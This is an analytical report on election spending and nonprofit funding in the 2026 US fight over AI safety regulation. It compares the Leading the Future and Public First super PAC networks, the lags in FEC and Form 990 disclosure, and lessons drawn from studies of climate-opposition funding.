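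The crypto super PAC Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, while the AI super PAC Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. AI companies are worth far more than crypto companies, so an industry's size is a poor guide to how much it spends on elections.

### Announced money and filed money

Leading the Future announced that its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and held $70 million in cash at the end of the year. The main committee's filing shows $50.3 million raised, including about $210,000 in bank interest. Think Big reported $5.5 million and American Mission $5.25 million, but each total included $5 million from the main committee. Excluding those transfers, the three super PACs had raised about $51 million.

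That leaves about $74 million of the announced total outside the FEC's records. Some of it presumably went to Build American AI. The three super PACs held just under $50 million at the end of the year, so the rest of the network would have had about $20 million of the $70 million in cash. Unless the nonprofit had already spent more than $50 million, the announced total must have included money that donors had promised but not yet given.

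Later events support that explanation. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* describes the network as starting with more than $100 million in pledges. Andreessen Horowitz gave a second $25 million in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give another $25 million, but NDTV Profit reports that he withdrew it after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator. The two $25 million sums would cover most of the gap. Brockman's withdrawal also shows why researchers shouldn't treat an announced total as money available to spend.

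The largest known gifts to the network, from its own filing, NOTUS and Citation Needed, are as follows.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
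| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, an investor | $500,000 | Think Big |
| By the end of 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises, linked to a co-founder of Palantir | $250,000 | American Mission |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future |

The Brockmans' gifts came about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz made its second gift in February, less than two months after Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The timing alone could suggest a reaction to the new law, but if the firm had pledged the money in 2025, February was only the payment date.

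Transformer's *Leading the Future*, a page in its campaign finance tracker, puts the main committee's income at $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. The committee then seems to have stopped attracting large gifts. It had $51.1 million in cash in March, sent $20 million to its two main arms in the second quarter, and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). After the election, Citation Needed put its fundraising at $75.1 million, which matches its contributions excluding interest. No visible rush of donations followed Illinois' adoption of SB 315, a new safety law, in July, but the committee had little need of more money with over $30 million unspent.

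Several published totals are too high because they count some money twice. Truthdig reports about $125.8 million in contributions to the main committee by late October, listing $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. These are the same $50 million, which the firm gave and the filing for 2025 then attributes to its two founders. Removing the duplicate gives $75.8 million. The error is easy to miss because the wrong total is close to the $125 million that the network had announced. Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million for the network also counts twice the $5 million that Leading the Future passed to Think Big in 2025.

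### How the safety side answered

In the 2026 elections, supporters of AI safety policy were responding to their opponents. Citation Needed's *Networks* describes Public First as a response to Leading the Future, and Sledge reports that its founders started it months after Leading the Future to counter that group's influence. Public First's structure is nearly the same as Leading the Future's. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead its party affiliates, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values.

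Large-scale funding came later still. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First Action secured a $20 million gift from Anthropic in the week of 13 February 2026, when the group's committees were starting to advertise. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic presented the gift as a response to the money already being used to oppose regulation. Scripps News' figures imply that Anthropic's gifts eventually reached about $40 million, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

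The safety side therefore began its campaign spending in response to an opponent's campaign fund. Meyer and Staggenborg's argument about venues explains this step well. A study that treats every AI super PAC as opposition to safety policy would wrongly count the safety side's response as part of that opposition.

Guardrails Alliance opposed candidates whom the AI industry supported. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that it spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom American Mission had supported. Guardrails Alliance spent another $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated Gomez. Its targets suggest that the group was another response to the industry's spending, but only its registration date could show where its launch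 falls in the sequence.

Public First's early figures also show the reporting lag. Citation Needed's summer tally listed its three super PACs as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. The income figure probably stopped at the end of March, as Leading the Future's did in the same tally, while the spending figure grew with each rapid report. Advertising could therefore appear in the records months before the contributions that paid for it.

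### The campaign against Alex Bores

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district is the clearest case of Leading the Future choosing a target because of a safety law. The network's first target was Bores, the state Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act. At the end of January 2026, it had entered only one other congressional race, in Texas, where it supported a Republican. It could have chosen among hundreds of other candidates who had no record on AI.

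Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending for him differ. UA.News, citing CNBC, reports about $15 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, while NDTV Profit attributes the same amount to Public First. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks together, and subtracting Think Big's $8.2 million leaves about $13 million for Bores.

The lower figure fits the filings better. Citation Needed's summer tally puts Public First's spending for all Democrats at $15.6 million. More than $1.6 million of that went to Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. That left at most $14 million for Bores and every other Democrat, unless the tally missed late spending.

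Bores lost on 23 June 2026. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent and another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, had 39.1 percent. Leading the Future claimed a success, but Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring incumbent, Jerry Nadler, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on his behalf. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS) also reports that many observers think the attacks helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry. The four-point margin doesn't show whether the attacks hurt him more than they helped.

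The choice of target is better evidence of motive than the result, but the campaign against Bores was an exception. Citation Needed breaks down the network's $37.3 million in independent expenditures.

| Type of spending | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million | 28% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
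| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0% |

To the nearest $100,000, all of the opposition spending was Think Big's spending against Bores. Yet Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law, were also running for Congress. If the network's main purpose was to punish legislators for safety policy, Wiener was at least as obvious a target as Bores. The network may have thought Wiener was too likely to win, or expected one defeat to be enough of a warning. Either way, the filings show one clear attempt to punish a legislator and no sign of a general policy of doing so.

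Support for friendly candidates is harder to connect with safety rules. NDTV Profit reports that many of the network's candidates had safe seats and little record on AI. Donors might support them to gain access to them on energy, chips, copyright or taxes as well as on safety. But Leading the Future needs votes in Congress for a federal law that overrides state laws, so support for safe incumbents could also be part of the campaign for preemption.

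The two networks sometimes supported the same candidate. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) found overlaps in several smaller races, including in Oklahoma and New Jersey. In Florida's 25th district, by contrast, Think Big spent $310,000 for the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, and Defending Our Values spent nearly $857,000 for the Republican Scott Singer. Support from Leading the Future is therefore not enough to classify a candidate as an opponent of safety rules. The advertisements rarely show a candidate's position either, since most avoided AI and discussed subjects such as immigration, health care and Trump, according to Particle.news.

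### Totals for both sides

The safety side outspent Leading the Future across the primaries and general election combined, according to both CNBC's and NDTV Profit's figures. Leading the Future was ahead in CNBC's figures for the general election alone, and in Citation Needed's summer tally, by $24.7 million to Public First's $20.8 million. The totals below are in millions of dollars and vary with the groups and dates they cover.

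| Source | Period | Leading the Future network | Safety side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNBC, relayed by UA.News | Primaries | about 26 | 32.1 |
| CNBC, relayed by UA.News | General election, to 20 October | about 8 | 6.9 |
| Citation Needed | Whole cycle, FEC reports | 37.3 | – |
| NDTV Profit | Whole cycle, partly from the groups | at least 54 | more than 63, Public First only |

CNBC's figures for the two categories add up to $73.0 million, which is $5.5 million less than its stated total of $78.5 million. The stated total is probably not a mistake, since the $58.1 million for primaries is 74 percent of it, the share CNBC reports. The other $5.5 million may have gone to contests that CNBC put in neither category, such as runoffs or special elections.

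Sledge's total for the primaries is $50.7 million, which is $7.4 million less than CNBC's. He counted only Leading the Future and Public First, while CNBC counted safety-side groups more broadly. If both totals include $26 million from Leading the Future, Public First spent about $24.7 million on primaries and other safety groups spent about $7.4 million.

The general election fits this explanation. HR NEWS reports that Public First spent nothing on general-election races until the last few days before 26 October, and had spent $1.1 million by that date. CNBC had already counted $6.9 million for the safety side by 20 October, so other groups had probably spent nearly all of it. One of them may have been a committee supporting Wiener, to which Public First transferred $3 million. Such a transfer counts as a contribution, and the recipient reports any advertising it buys.

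Leading the Future's $54 million total is about $17 million more than its independent expenditures in FEC records. Those records exclude its spending on state races, such as more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida's election for governor. They also exclude the network's running costs and Build American AI's issue advertising, which exceeded $5 million in three states. Public First's $63 million total is self-reported and probably covers similar items. These two totals are better estimates of overall spending, but the FEC figures are easier to verify and date.

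Final totals will not be available until committees file their reports 30 days after the general election. Those reports should change the donor lists more than the spending totals, because 24-hour reports have already covered most late advertising.

### The November results

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. The difference is weak evidence of which side had more influence, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Wiener and Rutinel both won with help from Public First.

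Leading the Future's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future spent about $5 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. In Florida, Donalds won the governorship and then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Sherrod Brown, the former senator whom Fairshake had helped unseat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning on voters' unease about data centers.

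Both networks had already cut their spending after the primaries. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed attributed this to public hostility toward AI and data centers. Conway said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give to Leading the Future again. The network nevertheless had $34 million in cash as the election approached, and it plans to spend in the 2028 campaign. Guardrails Alliance says it will keep opposing candidates the industry supports.

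## Think-tank and advocacy budgets

AI safety nonprofits were raising money years before anyone founded a nonprofit mainly to argue against them. Open Philanthropy began funding work on risks from advanced AI in 2015, and the Center for AI Safety was founded in 2022. Alliance for the Future and the Abundance Institute, two of the newer opposing groups, started in 2024. But many of the nonprofits that oppose AI safety rules are much older than these two and already had staff and donors when AI safety became a political issue. Tax returns are the main public record of what these groups raised and spent, but they come out later and are less precise than lobbying reports or super PAC filings.

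### What a Form 990 shows

A Form 990 gives a nonprofit's income, spending and assets for one year, names its directors and best-paid staff, and lists the larger grants it made. The smallest groups disclose much less. ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation*, a page from its database of returns, explains that nonprofits with under $200,000 in income and under $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form. Those with under $50,000 in income only have to send the IRS an electronic postcard, so a new campaign group run by two or three people may leave no financial record.

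A nonprofit's annual return does not date individual gifts. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year has until 15 May to file for the previous year, and it can get six more months by asking. If a donor gives it $1 million in January 2025, the return covering that gift may not be filed until November 2026.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | The donor makes the gift |
| 31 December 2025 | The nonprofit's tax year ends |
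| 15 May 2026 | The return is due |
| 16 November 2026 | The return is due if the nonprofit took the extension (the 15th is a Sunday) |

The gift can therefore stay out of the public record for about 22 months. A researcher can ask the nonprofit for a copy of the filing once it has been submitted, but the IRS and the data sites may take longer to post it. The filing includes the gift in a total for 2025, so a researcher can't distinguish it from one made in December, after Newsom had signed SB 53.

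Large nonprofits often use most of the filing extension. Donors Trust, which passes on money from conservative and libertarian donors, signed its return for 2024 on 13 November 2025. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, has a financial year that ends in October. According to the nonprofit data site Cause IQ, the IRS received the group's return for the year to October 2023 on 12 September 2024, and the group also filed in September in earlier years.

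### Why donors' names are missing

Nonprofits report their largest gifts on an attachment called Schedule B. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, most can leave donors' names and addresses out of the public copy, but private foundations and political organizations, such as super PACs, cannot.

Many advocacy groups don't give the IRS their donors' names either. Under a rule the Treasury published in May 2020, 501(c)(4) groups and trade associations report only the size of each large gift, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). They must keep the names in their own records in case the IRS examines them. Charities, which are 501(c)(3) organizations, must still report their donors' names to the IRS, according to the agency's *Instructions for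 Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024).

The amounts can still be revealing. American Edge's first return, for December 2019 to October 2020, showed a single donation of $4 million. At about that time, Facebook, as Meta was then called, had told the Washington Post that it was contributing to the group. Competition Policy International's *Meta Donated to Lobby to Fight Antitrust Bills* reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, argued from these two facts that Facebook might have founded American Edge as well as funded it.

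### Tracing a grant from the giver's return

Foundations have to list the grants they make, so a researcher can often find a nonprofit's funders by searching foundations' tax returns for its name. If a foundation gave a think tank $500,000 in 2024, the think tank's public return omits the foundation's name, but the foundation's own return lists the recipient and the amount.

The method fails when the giver isn't a nonprofit. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz don't file Form 990s, so their gifts become public only if they or the recipients announce them. Donors can also give through a donor-advised fund, a charity that holds their money and passes it on as they recommend. One such charity, Donors Trust, reported gross receipts of $345.5 million for 2024. Its return lists the groups it paid but not the donors who supplied the money.

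About three-quarters of the money that American groups opposing climate policy received between 2003 and 2018 had no identifiable source. *Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021) traced $2.65 billion to 49,354 grants from 3,787 foundations, out of $9.77 billion in total contributions.

In AI policy, the gap probably hides more of the opposition's funding than the safety side's. Foundations supply much of the AI safety side's money, and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants in a database that lists the month of each award. Companies and investors pay for much of the opposition. A study that relied only on donors' tax returns would make the safety side look better funded and organized than its opponents, partly because its donors are easier to see.

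### Brulle's 2014 study and its critics

The model for this kind of research is a 2014 study by the sociologist Robert Brulle, who later studied climate lobbying. He identified 118 organizations that opposed action on climate change and found tax returns for 91 of them. Their combined income from 2003 to 2010 was $7.2 billion, or just over $900 million a year. To trace the funders, he combined tax returns with the Foundation Center's grant records. Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers* describes the resulting sample of 140 foundations.

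Brulle's $900 million was the groups' total income, whatever they used it for. Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* pointed out that organizations in the study, such as the American Enterprise Institute and the Heritage Foundation, work on much else. Many readers still took the figure as the amount spent fighting climate policy. The Guardian's headline said conservative groups spent $1 billion a year on it, which the newspaper later changed to "up to $1bn".

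The most detailed criticism comes from an interested party, the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that was one of Brulle's 91 organizations and had received money from Exxon and from charities linked to the Koch family. In the center's *Climate Dollars* (2017), Steven Allen examined the groups' 2010 budgets and estimated that at most 5 to 6 percent of their spending went toward engaging the public on climate science. A single electricity cooperative in Colorado, whose income came from supplying power, accounted for more than a fifth of all the money. Allen also objected that not all of the American Enterprise Institute's budget funded opposition, because scholars there had argued for a carbon tax.

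Brulle's own later work largely confirms the point about budgets. For the 2021 study, he and his colleagues collected more than 615,000 documents from the websites of 128 organizations. They identified those about climate or energy with a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words they share, then multiplied each group's yearly spending by the share of its documents on those subjects. This gave an estimate of $36 million a year, compared with $616 million in total contributions. The paper gives the share as about 8 percent, but these two figures imply 6 percent. Allen counted only work on climate science in a single year, so the estimates aren't directly comparable, but both are far below the figure in the headlines.

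The correction also changes the timing. The groups' total funding looks flat, at $811 million in 2012 and $808 million in 2018, but the estimate for climate and energy work peaked at $57 million in 2012 and then declined. Anyone who used whole budgets to date the opposition would have missed that decline.

The same problem affects think tanks that write about AI alongside broadband, taxes and trade. Suppose a think tank spends $4 million a year and a quarter of its publications concern AI, which suggests that it spends about $1 million on AI. If half of those publications are about chip factories or AI in schools, and a few support safety testing, it spends less than $500,000 opposing safety rules. Publications are also a rough measure of effort, because one staff member meeting legislators can cost as much as twenty blog posts.

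Brulle and colleagues found that the climate opponents with the biggest budgets, such as Heritage and the Cato Institute, supplied about 60 percent of the climate spending, although climate and energy made up only 8 percent of their documents. Most of the rest came from medium-sized groups, many of which worked on nothing else. The researchers started with 508 candidates and dropped 380 that showed no sign of working on climate change. A study of AI policy spending needs the same screening, since a think tank that opposes regulation in general may never have taken a position on AI safety.

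### Groups founded for AI and older groups that added it

The table covers six organizations that often appear in accounts of the opposition. A dash means that no reliable figure is available.

| Organization | Founded | Position on AI safety rules | Yearly income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alliance for the Future | 2024 | Opposed | – |
| Abundance Institute | 2024 | Opposed to most new AI rules | $7.1 million (2024) |
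| American Edge Project | 2019 | Opposed to AI regulation in its advertising | $31.9 million (year to October 2023) |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 2014 | Mixed | $3.7 million (2023), $5.1 million (2024) |
| Chamber of Progress | 2021 | Opposed SB 1047 | – |
| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) | 2006 | Opposed SB 1047 | – |

Alliance for the Future is the clearest case of a group founded to oppose the AI safety side. Its founders came from effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and they presented the group as an answer to people warning of catastrophe. It started a few months after Biden's executive order and around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047. That timing fits countermobilization, but because the group was small, it is little evidence of how much money opponents were willing to spend.

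The Abundance Institute had much more money. Civic Intelligence, a site that republishes IRS data, lists one return for it, with $7.1 million in income and $1.5 million in assets. If this was its first return, the institute spent at least $5.5 million in its first year, more than the Foundation for American Innovation spent in any year from 2015 to 2024.

University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* describes the institute as inspired by the early web, which grew quickly and without regulation. That outlook is compatible with supporting some narrow safety rules, so the institute's support for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is better evidence of its position. The institute is also less new than its founding date suggests, because its chief executive, Christopher Koopman, previously ran a think tank at Utah State University that favored light regulation.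 It works on energy as well as AI. Part of its budget may therefore have paid for people to continue what they were already doing.

American Edge is an older group that added AI to its work. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* (2022) describes its early campaign, which used small businesses and fear of China to persuade lawmakers to oppose antitrust enforcement against large technology companies. In 2024 it used nearly the same arguments against AI rules, warning in Facebook advertisements that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* found that it spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on Facebook advertisements about AI from February to June of that year.

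That is about half of one percent of the $31.9 million American Edge had raised in its most recent reported year. It may well have spent more on AI elsewhere, but treating its whole income as opposition to AI safety would repeat the mistake people made with Brulle's figure. American Edge's financial year ended on 31 October 2023, one day after Biden signed his order, so it raised nearly all of the money before the safety side's first enacted gain. Meta had built the group for a different fight, and counting all its income would wrongly imply a huge campaign against AI safety policy that began before there was any to oppose.

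The Foundation for American Innovation shouldn't be counted as an opponent of AI safety policy without further evidence. It began as the Lincoln Network, a group for conservatives and libertarians in technology, and its staff disagree with parts of both camps. Samuel Hammond, its senior economist, called for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" in Politico in May 2023. Michael Kratsios, who became Trump's science adviser in 2025, sat on its board in 2023 and 2024. Two people can't define an organization's position, but their roles there are a reason not to assign its budget to one side.

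The foundation's returns also show how little a budget may reveal about AI. Its income fell from $4.4 million in 2021 to $3.9 million in 2022 and $3.7 million in 2023, when the number of organizations lobbying on AI at least doubled. In 2024 its income rose by 40 percent, but its spending rose by only 11 percent. The return would look the same whether donors gave the extra money for AI work or because a Republican victory looked likely.

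ITIF and Chamber of Progress both opposed SB 1047 in February 2024. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist, set up Chamber of Progress in 2021 to represent technology companies to Democrats. ITIF is a think tank that has favored light regulation of technology since its founding. Its Center for Data Innovation was already arguing against strict rules for algorithms in 2018, so AI safety policy can't have prompted its general preference for light regulation. Those earlier disputes concerned privacy and discrimination, however, and SB 1047 was a new kind of rule for the center to oppose.

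As with the older groups in Furuta and Bromley's climate study, the founding year of these organizations does not show when they took up the issue. Their first publication, advertisement or letter against a safety measure is a much better guide. By that standard, American Edge, Chamber of Progress and ITIF had all begun opposing AI safety rules by early 2024, after Biden's order and before any state legislature had passed a safety bill.

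### Money for AI safety

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security. It gave the Center for AI Safety about $5.2 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023. In 2023 it also gave RAND, a policy research organization, more than $15 million for work on AI and related subjects.

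These grants show that organized funding for AI safety existed well before the accelerationist nonprofits. Not all of them belong in a total for the AI safety side, because not every recipient seeks binding rules. The Georgetown center mostly publishes research, and much of its early work dealt with China, chips and the supply of skilled workers. The Center for AI Safety also pays for technical research and gives academics access to computing power. Counting whole budgets can therefore exaggerate the safety side's spending as well as the opposition's.

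A budget comparison can easily make whichever side the researcher dislikes look better funded. Allen cites a study by Matthew Nisbet that put the 2009 income of environmental groups at $1.7 billion and that of their opponents at $907 million. According to Allen, Brulle objected that environmental groups spent little of that money on politics, but three years later he published his own count of total income. A fair comparison for AI would estimate the share of each group's budget that paid for work on safety rules, using the same test for every group.

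Two other groups do more direct political work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), was a sponsor of SB 1047. It is legally separate from the Center for AI Safety, and adding their budgets together would count any grants between them twice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, also a 501(c)(4), lobbies in Washington for AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who now helps lead the Public First network, founded it in 2023.

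Both of these advocacy arms appeared in 2023, only about a year before Alliance for the Future and the Abundance Institute. The safety side had a long head start in research funding but a short one in lobbying. Its opponents could also rely on companies and trade groups that had been lobbying for decades.

### The dispute over policy fellows

Politico brought the safety side's funding to wide attention in October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed his order. Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit started in 2022 that places people with technical knowledge in government. Critics told him the fellows steered officials toward speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms such as discrimination.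 Some also argued that the rules the fellows favored, such as licenses for advanced models, would protect leading AI companies, including ones with ties to Open Philanthropy.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no particular policy goals and that its fellows worked on a wide range of AI risks. That answers the charge that Horizon gave fellows instructions, but a funder can also influence policy by paying for people who already share its priorities. Showing that this happened would require evidence of what the fellows advised, which grant records don't contain.

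In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped write parts of the executive order in the same year it received its grants from Open Philanthropy. RAND said that its funders do not determine its findings. Safety advocates had wanted the order's reporting requirements, so RAND's role is the strongest link in the articles between the funding and a policy gain. It does not prove that the funding produced the gain. Biden's staff consulted many organizations and may have chosen RAND because they already agreed with it.

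Politico also found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for a group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices in 2023. The association, which has run science fellowships in Congress for decades, said that the companies had no say in choosing the fellows, a defense much like Horizon's and with the same weakness.

The articles support the opposition's claim that organized AI safety funding came first, at least among nonprofits. Horizon was recruiting fellows in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before Andreessen Horowitz registered its own lobbyists. The founders of Leading the Future exaggerated when they described the safety side as a vast force in 2025, but a funded safety network did exist. Funding isn't a policy gain, though, and if the opposition organized because it noticed a well-financed network in Washington,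 it was reacting to that network's existence and access to officials, which is a weaker trigger than a law or even a bill.

### Comparisons the returns allow

The returns for 2022 to 2024 can show whether older groups raised more money after AI safety became a political issue. American Edge offers an unusually clean comparison because its financial year ended a day after Biden signed the order. Its next return, due no later than September 2025, covers almost exactly the first twelve months under the order, including all of SB 1047's passage through the legislature. A large rise in funding would be consistent with a reaction to AI safety policy, but Meta was also facing antitrust cases and new rules on children's safety, so a researcher would first have to separate American Edge's AI work from its other work.

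Calendar-year returns are harder to use. The 2023 return combines ten months before the order with two months after it. The 2024 return gives one figure for a year in which SB 1047 passed the legislature and was vetoed, and Trump won the election. That figure doesn't distinguish a donor who gave in March to fight the bill from one who gave in December because a friendly administration was about to take office. Foundation grants can be dated more closely when the foundation announces the date of an award, but corporate gifts usually can't.

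Returns for 2025 are the first that could show how donors responded to the fight over the moratorium, the RAISE Act and SB 53. They will also give the first full accounts of nonprofits founded that year, such as Build American AI, though without their donors' names. The last of these returns are due in mid-November 2026, and data sites will need time to add them. They can provide little evidence of reactions to the enactment of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which became law late in the year. The 2026 returns will cover the first full year after both signatures, and nonprofits can file them as late as 15 November 2027.
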